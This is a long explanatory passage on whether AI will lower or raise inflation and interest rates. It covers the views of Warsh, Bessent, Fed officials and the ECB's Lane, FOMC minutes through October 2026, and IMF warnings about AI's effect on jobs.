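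Across the economy, firms can now produce more with the staff they have. Until spending catches up, supply outruns demand, sellers compete harder for customers, and inflation falls. A central bank that had kept rates high to hold spending down can then lower them. A rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 gives a sense of how far. For an economy at full employment with a 2 percent inflation target, it is

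interest rate = neutral rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2).

If the neutral rate is 1 percent, inflation of 2.5 percent calls for an interest rate of 3.75 percent, and inflation of 1 percent calls for 1.5 percent.

The example keeps the neutral rate at 1 percent, an assumption disputed by officials who expect AI to push rates up. It also keeps wage growth at 4 percent. Once workers ask for a share of the gains and win raises of 5.5 percent, unit labour costs rise by 2.5 percent again, so the fall in inflation may last only as long as pay lags behind productivity. The example also adds 1.5 points to productivity growth, nearly twice the 0.8 points that the IMF thinks AI could add to world growth at most. In late August 2026 American inflation stood at 3.7 percent on the Fed's preferred measure, 1.7 points above target. Even if every extra point of productivity growth took a full point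 off inflation, 0.8 points would close less than half of that gap.

### Warsh before he took office

Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, made his boldest case for this view as an outside critic of the Fed. In *The Federal Reserve's Broken Leadership*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, Warsh (2025) wrote that the Fed should discard its forecast of weak growth and high inflation because AI "will be a significant disinflationary force". He gave no date or conditions. He added that one more percentage point of productivity growth a year would double living standards within a generation. That is right if the extra point adds to existing growth, since incomes double in about 47 years at 1.5 percent a year and in 28 years at 2.5 percent. The extra point alone would raise incomes by about a third over those 28 years.

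In the same article, Warsh also argued for lower rates on grounds unrelated to AI. The Fed owns nearly $7 trillion of assets, mostly government and mortgage bonds it bought in past crises, and those assets keep long-term borrowing costs down. Warsh wanted the Fed to shrink its holdings, which would tighten credit, and to offset the tightening with a lower short-term rate.

His own theory of inflation is hard to reconcile with the unit-labour-cost story. He rejected as "dogma" the idea that inflation comes from an economy growing too much and workers earning too much, and instead blamed governments that spend and print too much money. His case is easier to follow in terms of total spending. If spending in dollars grows by 5 percent a year and output by 2 percent, prices rise by about 3 percent. If AI lifts output growth to 3.5 percent and spending growth stays at 5 percent, prices rise by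 about 1.5 percent. This version doesn't depend on wages, but it works only if the Fed and the government keep total spending from speeding up along with output.

In a January 2026 interview with the head of a financial company, Warsh called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" and described its gains as "structurally disinflationary", according to Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom*. President Trump, who had been demanding lower rates, announced on 30 January that he was nominating Warsh.

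Warsh was already more careful at his Senate confirmation hearing on 21 April. In Rev's transcript, *Warsh Confirmation Hearing*, the Republican senator John Kennedy summed up the argument he had been hearing from Warsh for months, that AI makes workers so productive that companies need not raise prices, so inflation is no longer a problem and rates can come down. Kennedy asked whether Warsh really believed that right now. "No, that is not how I would characterize the story on AI," Warsh replied, though he insisted that the economy's potential was "growing quite quickly". When Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked whether cutting rates from about 3.5 percent to 1 percent by the end of the year would push prices up, Warsh would not say. He objected to previewing decisions and said he could not discuss interest rates apart from the Fed's bond holdings.

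Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked him how much his view of rates depended on the gains arriving quickly. He guessed that building data centres would add a few tenths of a percent to demand. The addition to supply "could be considerably bigger", he said, but "we can't bank on that". He argued that because interest rates take perhaps six to twelve months to affect the economy, the Fed has to set them for the economy it expects, and a central bank that waits for proof of a productivity boom will always be late. He added that policymakers who judge wrongly must admit it and correct course. Because of the same lag, a mistaken rate cut would go on adding to inflation for months after the Fed had noticed its error.

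### Warsh as chairman

In July, two months into the job, Warsh told Congress that the Fed did not know how much the economy would gain from spending on AI. His testimony, *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2026), contains no forecast that AI will lower inflation. He described productivity growth as strong but "predating gains from AI adoption", so that growth cannot be used as proof that AI was already holding prices down. He was more positive when answering House members' questions the same day, calling AI "a huge opportunity", according to FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI ‘hasn’t displaced workers’ so far, has boosted productivity* (2026).

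The next day, when a senator asked about prices, Warsh said he suspected that the AI boom would raise measured prices over the following twelve months, according to Axios' *Warsh* (2026). He argued that a one-time rise need not be inflationary because supply responds, as when high chip prices lead manufacturers to make more chips. Many economists would accept this distinction between a single jump in prices and continuing inflation, but it applies equally to price falls. If AI cuts costs once, prices settle at a lower level and inflation returns to its old rate. To be "structurally" disinflationary, AI has to raise productivity growth year after year, which is probably why Warsh so often says that AI is changing the speed of invention.

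Warsh (2026) made his strongest claims about AI, and was most careful about its consequences, at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 28 August. In his speech, *In Our Time*, he said that AI had progressed faster than even its evangelists predicted a couple of years earlier. He cited reports that the two leading laboratories were selling tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for, at a rate of more than $100 billion a year, over 500 percent more than a year before. He called AI "a new variable—potentially a new factor of production".

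Factors of production are the inputs that economists use to explain output, traditionally labour and capital. Standard accounting treats AI as part of capital, since it runs on data centres and software, and counts any further contribution as total factor productivity. If AI were a separate factor, firms could buy some of what they now get from workers by the token, in whatever quantity they could afford. Potential output would then depend on the supply of computing as well as on how many people want to work, and it could grow much faster than it has in the past. Few central bankers have said anything closer to the idea of transformative AI than Warsh, but he said "potentially" and drew no conclusion about growth, inflation or interest rates.

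He asked questions instead, and his old argument depends on the answers:

- Will AI cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, and if so, when?
- Will tokens compete with workers or complement them?
- Will the next generation of models need even more capital, or will the models help to devise a cheaper way of building them? If they need more, companies will go on bidding for chips and electricity for years.
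- Who will get the gains? Warsh thought that AI laboratories, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud companies might keep a large part at first. AI lowers consumer prices only to the extent that firms pass their savings on.
- Will tokens for older models fall in price to what it costs to produce one more?

Warsh left these matters to a Fed task force and said that its findings would have "no bearing" on current decisions. In describing the current economy, he mentioned AI only as a source of investment, responsible for more than half of the year's growth in capital spending. He cited the 3.7 percent inflation figure, said that the Fed's main focus should be on prices, and said he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive. He also said that wage growth had not been a reliable guide to future inflation "for a very long time". People who argue that lower unit labour costs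 would allow lower rates therefore cannot cite the chairman in support of the link from wages to prices.

On 16 September the committee raised rates by a quarter point, its first move under Warsh (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). At the October press conference, according to the Federal Reserve transcript, Warsh said that productivity growth was strong and that "inflation is too high". Both can easily be true when energy prices are rising and companies are spending heavily. In November he opened a conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco by saying that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. According to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026), he spent longer on the risks than in earlier speeches and did not mention inflation.

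Warsh still believes that AI will make the economy grow faster, but since taking office he has stopped using it as a reason to expect lower rates. His new job explains part of the change, since a chairman speaks for colleagues and moves markets, but higher inflation explains more. Van Hollen gave a less flattering explanation at the hearing, saying that Warsh favoured tight money after the 2008 crisis and embraced lower rates when a president who wanted them was choosing a Fed chair. Warsh replied that his opinions change when the facts do. The September rate increase counts in his favour, because Trump had wanted the opposite. Levin (2026) argues in a newspaper column, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, that the remaining difficulty is timing, since the disinflation is a long-run bet and AI is adding to inflation now.

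### Bessent and the White House

Bessent told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States was "on the cusp" of a productivity boom like that of the 1990s, according to a report carried by KVIA. Technology executives had told him that the gains might start to arrive in the first half of 2026, and he thought the economy could grow without inflation because AI might need fewer workers. Asked how the country should prepare, he said, "If the inflation numbers are low, then we should be cutting rates."

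The executives' timing looks too early, since total factor productivity barely grew in the year to early 2026, according to the adjusted figure that St. Louis Fed economists cited.

In January 2026 Bessent wrote that Trump wanted a Fed chair with "an open, Greenspan-like mind" and that the country could have another 1990s boom without a Fed that "throws the brakes on" (Fortune 2026). By April, with the war against Iran raising fuel prices, he thought the Fed should "wait and see" before lowering rates, according to Semafor's *Bessent*. In June he was confident again, and named AI and strong energy exports as the modern equivalent of the 1990s productivity gains, according to *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Says U.S. Can Achieve 3% GDP Growth* (Richmond 2026).

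After the September increase he urged the Fed's policymakers to keep an open mind about rates. 金融界's *贝森特喊话美联储* (2026), a Chinese-language account of his remarks, adds that he compared current growth favourably with growth in the Greenspan years and gave deregulation and AI equal weight as restraints on inflation. This was a shift from July 2025, when he would have cut rates if inflation was low. With inflation now well above target, he was asking the Fed to allow for gains still to come.

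Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser at the White House, made a narrower case in October 2025, for leaving rates alone in a strong economy rather than cutting them. Axios' *Trump's economic adviser* (2025) quotes him calling AI "quite a deflationary thing". Hassett, who worked at the Fed in the 1990s, recalled that Greenspan had let unemployment stay very low "without having to lift rates", and said the Fed had a similar opportunity now.

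Both men have reasons apart from AI to favor lower rates. They serve a president who campaigns openly for them, and Bessent's department pays the interest on the federal debt. A rate one percentage point lower saves the Treasury $10 billion a year on every trillion dollars it borrows.

### Greenspan's bet

In 1996, US unemployment had fallen to a level at which most economists expected inflation to pick up, and several Fed officials wanted to raise interest rates before it did. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, believed that computers had expanded the economy's capacity. His view helped persuade the Fed to hold rates steady that year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

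| | Fed's target rate, end of year (%) | Consumer price inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) | Rate minus inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 5.50 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 1996 | 5.25 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 1997 | 5.50 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 1998 | 4.75 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1999 | 5.50 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 2000 | 6.50 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Between 1996 and 1998, unemployment fell by almost a percentage point and inflation nearly halved. If the Fed had raised rates sharply in 1996, it would probably have put people out of work to prevent inflation that was not coming. *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws the strongest lesson for today. It argues that economic statistics describe the past and are least complete when production methods are changing quickly. A Fed that relied on them alone could miss an AI boom, raise rates and slow the development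 of AI, which would delay the evidence it was waiting for.

The table also shows that Greenspan's decision gives little support to the case for low rates. He declined to raise them, but they stayed between two and more than three points above inflation throughout. The cuts of late 1998 followed Russia's default and the near-collapse of a large hedge fund. After September 2026 the Fed's rate was 3¾ to 4 percent, barely above inflation of 3.7 percent. It was about 1.5 points above consumer price inflation without food and energy, which was 2.4 percent in August. Even that gap is well below any in the table, so the Fed would have to raise rates to match Greenspan's after adjusting for inflation.

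Greenspan also had help that Warsh lacks. Oil prices collapsed in 1998, a strong dollar made imports cheaper, and the federal budget moved into surplus. In 2026 a war has raised energy prices, and by Warsh's own count inflation has run too high for 65 months. Greenspan's successful bet is also only one case. Many economists think officials contributed to the inflation of the 1970s because they were slow to recognize that decade's productivity slowdown and so overestimated potential output. Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, called the administration's account of the 1990s "rather distorted", Fortune reported. According to Yung's *AI Boom Complicates Fed's Path To Lower Rates*, Fed officials who studied the same episode took it as a reason to be patient about cutting rates.

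In May 2026 Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, proposed choosing between the two readings by asking whether people see the boom coming (Axios, *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates*, 2026). In 1995 faster productivity growth surprised almost everyone, so supply rose before spending did, which left room for lower rates. By 1999 everyone expected the boom to continue, households and firms were spending the gains in advance, and the Fed had to watch for inflation. The BIS simulation of 2024 produced the same contrast between unexpected and expected gains. At Jackson Hole Warsh himself said expectations for investment and corporate earnings were "running quite high". By Goolsbee's test, 2026 is therefore closer to 1999, when Greenspan began raising the Fed's rate, which went from 4.75 to 6.5 percent in eleven months.

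## The view that AI will push up demand, prices and interest rates first

Companies building data centres buy chips, steel, electricity and electricians' labour. This spending adds to demand straight away, while any extra output that AI makes possible comes later. Many Federal Reserve officials therefore think that AI is raising American inflation for now. Some also expect it to keep interest rates higher even after the productivity gains arrive. The economic reasoning for that is different, so they could be right about interest rates even if the worry about inflation turned out to be wrong.

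### Jefferson and Barr in February 2026

Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November 2025 that data centres "compete with other production processes for land, energy, and other inputs" (reported in Cingari, 2026, *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*). He made the argument more fully on 6 February 2026 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

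In *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*, Jefferson (2026) noted that output per hour in American business had grown by 2.2 percent a year since the start of 2020, against 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. He thought that if this lasted, the economy could expand and real pay could rise without adding to inflation, and that it might help bring inflation back to 2 percent. But excitement about AI was already driving a boom in data centre construction, and he warned that this demand could raise inflation temporarily unless the Fed acted to offset it. He also said that a lasting rise in productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, "at least temporarily".

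Michael Barr, a Fed governor, was blunter eleven days later. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) accepted that AI could let wages and output grow faster without pushing up inflation. But he said firms would want more capital to take advantage of the technology and households expecting better pay would save less, which would raise the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance. In the short run, data centres could also need more power than the grid can supply. He therefore thought the AI boom "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

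Barr had already raised his long-run estimate of the neutral rate slightly in 2025 because of higher productivity. He attributed this productivity mainly to labour-saving investment during the pandemic and a surge of new firms, and little of it to AI. He expects AI to push the neutral rate up too.

Both men disagreed with investors, who in February expected rate cuts in June and September and saw no chance of a rise, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split, impact of AI*. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026) noted that they also disagreed with the Trump administration and with Kevin Warsh, then its nominee to lead the Fed.

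### Spending tomorrow's income today

Part of Barr's argument is that households may spend more now because they expect AI to raise their incomes. Suppose a couple take home $80,000 a year, spend all of it, and become convinced that AI will raise their income to $90,000 within five years. If they prefer a steady standard of living, they might borrow or draw on savings to spend $85,000 now. Firms cannot yet produce more, so if every household did the same, spending would exceed what the economy can produce by about 6 percent, and prices would rise.

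In the 2024 BIS simulation, inflation rises early in the version where people foresee the gains from AI. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis doubt that real households behave this way. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), Alisdair McKay says he does not think many people connect a richer economy with "I'm going to be richer", and his colleague Cristina Arellano is also sceptical. Americans do not seem to be saving more out of fear for their jobs either, since the personal saving rate is close to its historic low.

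McKay sees a stronger effect through the stock market. The S&P 500 rose by 80 percent between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and late July 2026, led by technology companies. He estimates that shareholders spend about three cents a year out of each extra dollar of stock wealth, which adds between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP to consumption each year. Shareholders spend more because they feel richer, whether or not they have an opinion about AI and productivity. The effect is strongest among the wealthiest tenth of households, who own almost 90 percent of American shares.

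Companies are also investing before the gains arrive. The five largest investors in data centres spent about $200 billion on capital projects in 2024, and forecasters expect their spending to approach $1 trillion by 2027. Total private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion. Yet McKay found that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because builders are putting up fewer homes. Mortgage rates above 7 percent deter buyers, and data centres compete with homebuilding for materials and funds.

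Imports also weaken the demand effect. *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI investment accounted for about 65 percent of American growth over the three quarters before November 2026. Slok added that the true share is probably smaller once one subtracts equipment bought abroad. A chip made in Taiwan counts as American business spending but uses no American factory capacity. So the strongest version of the demand story, in which AI has pushed total spending far beyond capacity, doesn't fit the data well, but a milder version does. McKay said that whatever AI has added to the economy's capacity so far, it "has brought a larger increase in demand".

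### How faster growth raises the neutral rate

The claim about long-run interest rates comes from a standard textbook formula:

r* = ρ + γg

Here r* is the neutral rate after inflation. ρ (rho) measures impatience, the extra return people would want for waiting a year to consume even if they expected to be no richer by then. g is the growth rate of consumption per person, which over long periods is close to the growth rate of output per person. γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Someone who becomes 1 percent richer values an extra dollar 1 percent less if γ is 1, and 1.5 percent less if γ is 1.5.

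The formula gives the return that would make someone willing to lend. A lender gives up a dollar of spending today and gets it back with interest next year. Impatience reduces the value of next year's dollar by ρ percent, and being g percent richer by then reduces it by a further γ × g percent. The interest has to make up for both, so it equals their sum. If the rate were lower, people would rather borrow and spend, and the economy would overheat, while at a higher rate they would rather save, and sales would fall.

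The table sets ρ at 0.5 percent, a plausible value chosen for illustration.

| Growth per person (g) | Neutral rate if γ = 1 | Neutral rate if γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 8.0% |

When growth per person rises from 1 to 2 percent, the neutral rate rises by 1 point in one case and 1.5 points in the other. With 2 percent inflation added, the Fed's neutral setting would go from 3.5 to 4.5 percent, or from 4 to 5.5 percent. The IMF's range for AI, an extra 0.1 to 0.8 points of growth a year, would raise the neutral rate by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The last row is closer to what transformative AI would mean, with interest rates that rich countries have rarely seen outside periods of high inflation. Anyone who expects AI to multiply growth while interest rates stay low has to explain why the formula would not hold.

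The formula assumes an economy of identical people who all share in the growth. Arellano notes that the neutral rate depends mainly on the growth of consumption, and that the technology sector makes up about 15 percent of American output but only 7 percent of consumption. Growth that consists largely of data centres may therefore raise the neutral rate by less than the formula implies.

Under the formula, faster growth raises the neutral rate, which can offset the effect on interest rates of the lower inflation that Warsh and Bessent expect. Barr's conclusion can therefore hold even if AI lowers inflation. As before, Taylor's rule gives an interest rate of 3.75 percent when the neutral rate is 1 percent and inflation is 2.5 percent. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth and takes half a point off inflation, the rule gives 3 percent if the neutral rate stays at 1 percent. With γ = 1,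 the neutral rate rises to 1.5 percent and the rule gives 3.5 percent. With γ = 1.5, the neutral rate rises to 1.75 percent and the rule gives the original 3.75 percent.

### Lane's cases and the Sintra panel

Philip Lane of the ECB wrote *AI and monetary policy* (Lane, 2026) as a speech for a research conference in Rome, and a colleague delivered it for him on 6 July 2026. Lane started with the textbook case, in which AI raises productivity permanently, everyone quickly understands this, and inflation rises early because people spend in advance. He then relaxed the assumptions to consider other cases.

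People may be slow to change their spending habits. They are also very uncertain about whether AI will raise their pay or replace them, and they will probably find out gradually rather than know in advance. In that case, the early inflation would be much weaker.

Inflation also depends on who gets the income. If AI makes workers more productive, their pay rises by an amount that depends on their bargaining power. If it mainly makes capital more productive, the income goes to the owners of capital, who tend to be wealthier and save a larger share of what they earn. Demand would then spread less widely through the economy, and inflation would be lower.

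Lane set two further influences against these, the upfront cost of computing infrastructure and the demand for energy. ECB economists had studied an extreme case in which gas-fired power stations supply all the electricity for AI data centres. Gas prices in Europe and Asia could then rise by about 9 percent by 2026, but AI would account for only about 2 percentage points of that. In a simulation by IMF economists, AI raised American electricity prices by 8.6 percent by 2030. These increases are noticeable but far smaller than the energy shocks of recent wars.

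Lane distinguished two paths for the neutral rate. If AI follows the usual S-shaped pattern of new technologies, firms adopt it slowly, then quickly, and then the gains level off. Productivity ends up permanently higher, but its growth and the neutral rate return to their old levels. In the formula, g rises from 1 to 2 percent and then falls back to 1. If AI instead speeds up invention itself, g stays at 2 percent and the neutral rate remains permanently higher.

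This distinction creates a difficulty for Warsh, because the lasting fast growth he described in San Francisco in November is Lane's case of faster invention. The more seriously one takes Warsh's account of AI's possible effects, the higher the interest rate the textbook model prescribes in the long run. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Jefferson made much the same argument three days earlier, saying that permanently faster productivity growth may make firms want to invest more and so raise interest rates.

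Lane also described a less orderly path, based on work by the economist Ricardo Caballero at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Optimism about AI attracts money for investment, which then seems to justify the optimism. Interest rates are high during the surge, then fall sharply because capital has become abundant and its owners save much of their income. If investors lose confidence along the way, the process can end in a crash.

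AI could justify higher interest rates in the United States and lower ones in the euro area. If AI production stays in America and China, with most of its suppliers in Asia, Europe would pay more for commodities and components but have little investment boom. Investors might also move money out of Europe. European firms could still become more productive by licensing foreign AI, which would leave the region with higher incomes, weak investment and a lower neutral rate. Lane saw early signs of this in euro-area investors' large holdings of American technology shares and the region's large imports of American intellectual property. He concluded that the net effect on the neutral rate was uncertain and that the ECB should follow the data. When the ECB did raise its rate that summer, it cited the conflict in the Middle East, according to the Federal Reserve's September minutes.

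Five days before Lane's speech, Warsh discussed AI with three other central bank heads, Christine Lagarde of the ECB, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England and Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada, at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, near Lisbon. The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) reports no open dispute about interest rates that summer. Most of the policymakers there agreed that it would be risky to cut rates in anticipation of productivity gains while demand was already strong, and Warsh himself called inflation too high.

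They disagreed about what comes later and who benefits. Warsh said that Fed officials had become more open to the idea that AI would eventually bring prices down. Lagarde was concerned about Europe, which lags in AI investment and has few of the leading companies. She described Europe and the United States as "sort of hostage to each other" in making progress. The Next Web attributes no separate position on rates to Bailey or Macklem. It concluded that the panel agreed on how big the question was but on very little of the answer.

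### The Fed's minutes from December 2025 to October 2026

At the Fed's December 2025 meeting, policymakers' only recorded remark about AI was that it might raise productivity without adding to price pressures. In January, "several" participants still expected productivity gains from technology or deregulation to lower inflation, BusinessWorld reported. But "most" warned that inflation might be slow to return to 2 percent, and "several" wanted the committee to say that its next move could be a rate rise, the first recent mention of that possibility in the minutes. Fed staff forecast that growth would outpace potential output and so add to inflation, which contradicted Warsh's argument. Two Fed governors, Christopher Waller and Stephen Miran, still voted to cut rates.

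By May, individual officials were publicly arguing against lower rates. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, called it "risky to rely on the prospect of higher productivity growth", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits*. Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, said that AI investment was visibly raising the prices of chips, software, construction labour, electricity and water, and that companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data centre plans.

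At the June meeting, Warsh's first as chairman, "many" participants expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up prices for technology products and electricity, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC minutes participants generally saw upside risks to price stability as elevated* (2026). Only "some" said productivity gains from AI would eventually reduce costs, and they added that this would take time. Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026) describes one faction that saw lasting price pressure from the AI buildout and another that expected falling energy prices to calm inflation.

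In July the committee again left rates unchanged, but three voters dissented in favour of a rise. Continuum Economics' *FOMC Minutes* inferred that more participants wanted a rise than the votes showed. The ABA Banking Journal reported that "many" participants thought tightening would probably be necessary if inflation did not decline. In September all twelve voters agreed to raise rates.

Fed staff attributed the higher inflation mostly to past tariff increases, energy and input costs from the war in the Middle East, and higher consumer technology prices caused by the AI buildout. They estimated August inflation at 3.8 percent on the Fed's preferred measure, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, and at 3.4 percent excluding food and energy. The official figures, published two weeks later, were 3.4 and 3 percent, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed minutes*.

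Part of that gap came from a new measurement method, which staff had expected to lower both figures by 0.2 points. Among other changes, government statisticians stopped counting flash drives and similar storage devices as software. AI demand for memory chips had made those devices more expensive, and Fed economists estimated that the devices might explain about a quarter of the rise in prices in the software category between November 2025 and March 2026.

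AI's contribution to inflation is clearest in the prices of particular goods. Apple raised the price of its iPad Air by 25 percent in June and blamed the cost of memory and storage, and in October American smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. Electricity prices were rising by 6.9 percent a year at the end of 2025, and economists at Goldman Sachs expect data centres to account for about 40 percent of the growth in electricity demand over five years. But they estimate that higher electricity prices add only 0.2 percentage points to overall inflation in 2026, as Cingari reported. Many Fed officials believe that, even without energy and tariffs, inflation would be stuck between 2.5 and 3 percent. AI explains some of that, but it is not the only cause of America's inflation.

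### The October split

At its latest meeting, on 27 and 28 October, the committee left rates unchanged by ten votes to two. Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted a rise. The disagreement was wider than the vote. According to Rogers (2026), in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*, "some" participants favoured an immediate increase, and "a few" who supported waiting called it "a close call".

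The officials disagreed mostly about when to raise interest rates. "Almost all" thought further rises "would likely be appropriate", Lichtenberg reports. "Many" said that the AI buildout was straining supply and making technology goods more expensive, and "several" saw the pressure spreading beyond industries that data centres affect directly. Still, most expected inflation to ease eventually as price pressures from tariffs, energy and the AI buildout weakened, according to a summary of the minutes by 中财网, a Chinese financial news site.

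Participants disagreed more about what the investment would bring. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, some argued that AI's productivity gains would expand output without tightening the labour market, while others worried that companies were over-investing, which would lead to disappointing returns and leave less money for other kinds of investment.

October's consumer and producer price readings, released in November, were both high and strengthened the case for a rate rise. Waller, who had voted for a cut in January, said he was leaning towards a quarter-point increase in December and that the committee should consider a half point if inflation ran hot. Investors put the odds of a quarter-point rise at more than 90 percent. The committee next meets on 8 and 9 December.

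Higher rates may not do much about AI's share of inflation. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, argues that AI-related demand is "largely beyond the Fed's reach" because an extra quarter point barely affects the companies building data centres. To offset their spending, the Fed would have to cause something close to a recession for people with mortgages, car loans and small businesses. Most participants thought in October that wage growth was already consistent with 2 percent inflation, so those households are not what is driving prices up.

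A central banker could reply that the Fed's job is to control total spending and that it cannot choose who cuts back. That is correct but uncomfortable, because by McKay's figures housing has already shrunk to make room for data centres. Local voters may slow data centre construction more directly, since measures restricting it passed in 44 places in the November elections.

### What would settle the argument

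Advocates of lower interest rates and officials who expect higher ones make different predictions about prices, productivity and rates. Data already exist to test some of these predictions.

If AI is lowering costs, prices should fall first in the industries that use it most. Programmers adopted AI earlier than almost anyone, yet software prices, which used to fall, have been flat or rising since generative AI arrived. Horwich counts this as evidence against the view that AI is lowering inflation, though the figures are harder to interpret because they include hardware that became more expensive. European researchers, however, found lower inflation in sectors where more firms had adopted AI. If the American software price figures start to fall now that they exclude storage devices, the case for lower interest rates will look stronger than it did in 2026.

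The prices of chips, memory and electricity will indicate how long the demand effect lasts. Warsh thinks manufacturers will respond to high prices by making more, and Goldman Sachs expects electricity inflation to slow to about 3.5 percent by 2028. If these prices level off and inflation in the rest of the index does not pick up, the AI boom will have caused a one-time rise in prices that the Fed could have ignored. Jefferson and Barr's concern will have been justified if the increases keep spreading to goods and services that need few chips, as "several" participants suspected in October.

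AI's effects on productivity will take longer to appear outside the technology industry. The San Francisco Fed's productivity measure, adjusted in the same way as the St. Louis economists' figure, has been trending down since 2024. The information industry, where AI should have helped first, makes up only about 6 percent of GDP, so even a boom there would barely change the national figure. Economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum in spring 2026 expected notable gains from AI to take another two years in most sectors.

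The neutral rate is the hardest to judge, because officials can only infer it from how the economy responds to actual rates. If spending stays strong and inflation stays high through 2027 with the Fed's rate above 4 percent, after allowing for energy prices, the neutral rate has probably risen. To decide whether the rise is permanent, officials would have to distinguish Lane's S-shaped path from his path of faster invention. The two look the same until the point when growth would slow on the S-shaped path, which might not come until the late 2030s.

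Both sides could be right over different horizons. Inflation from the buildout could last until about 2028, and the disinflation could follow around 2030. Suppose that by then AI has brought inflation down to 2 percent and added half a point to growth, which with γ = 1 raises the neutral rate from 1 to 1.5 percent. Taylor's rule would then give an interest rate of 3.5 percent. Bessent could say that AI had brought rates down from their level in late 2026. Barr could say that AI had kept rates half a point higher, because without its effect on growth the rule would have given 3 percent once inflation was back on target.

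They cannot both be right about 2026. PCE inflation was 4.1 percent in May, and Warsh himself estimates that a change in interest rates takes six to twelve months to affect the economy. Rate cuts that spring, which President Trump wanted, would have added to spending in the winter, while companies were still bidding against each other for chips and power.

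## The view that AI will disrupt jobs faster than economies can adjust

Officials who argue about AI and interest rates mostly assume that people who lose work to AI will soon find other work. Kristalina Georgieva of the IMF is the most prominent official to question this assumption. She has compared AI's effect on jobs to a tsunami since May 2024. New technologies have always destroyed some jobs and created others, but she worries that AI may do so too quickly for workers to move from the old jobs to the new ones.

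### Why speed matters

In the IMF staff note *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) accept that past technologies did not raise unemployment in the long run. The harm came during the transition, and they expect more harm when change is fast. If a change takes a working generation, older workers can retire from the shrinking occupations while younger ones choose different careers.

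If a working life lasts forty years, about 2.5 percent of an occupation's original members retire each year. Retirement alone could then absorb the loss of half the occupation's jobs over twenty years. If the same loss happened in five years, retirement would cover only a quarter of it, and the rest would have to come from layoffs or from people leaving for other work.

In April 2026, a member of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's outside panel of economists cited the decline of American manufacturing as a reason to doubt that AI will be very disruptive. Manufacturing took fifty years and several external shocks to fall from a third of employment to a tenth, according to the New York Fed's *Minutes of the Spring 2026 Economic Advisory Panel Meeting* (2026). Its share fell by about 2.4 percent a year, close to the pace of retirement in the example. Georgieva's warning depends on AI moving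 much faster than that.

Even a slow decline in jobs hurts some people, mostly those looking for a first job, because an employer that shrinks by not replacing retirees stops hiring. If Georgieva's warning is right, the data should therefore show fewer first jobs before it shows more layoffs.

### From "very little time" to "slow-moving"

IMF chief Kristalina Georgieva said at an event in Zurich in May 2024 that AI would hit the labour market like a tsunami. "We have very little time to get people ready for it," she added (Confino, 2024, *AI will hit the labor market like a 'tsunami,' IMF chief warns*). Confino thought she sounded more worried than in January, when the IMF published the research behind the warning.

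At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva described AI as "like a tsunami hitting the labor market" and told the audience to "wake up", according to Fortune. She had also become more specific about who would be hurt. AI was taking over the tasks that usually make up entry-level jobs, she said, which made it harder for young people to get a good start, and the middle class would "inevitably" suffer too. In February she told an Indian interviewer there was already evidence that the impact was "very significant", according to Business Today.

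In October, at the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok, Georgieva changed her metaphor. The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) quotes her as saying, "It is a slow-moving tsunami, but [a] tsunami nonetheless." Young people were still her first concern, but *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming* (Fore, 2026) reports that she also said, "Burst the myth that AI is shrinking demand for people." She said AI was only shifting demand from some workers to others, although that "may not be the case in the future". Three days later, in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) wrote that "there is no apparent impact on the job market" so far.

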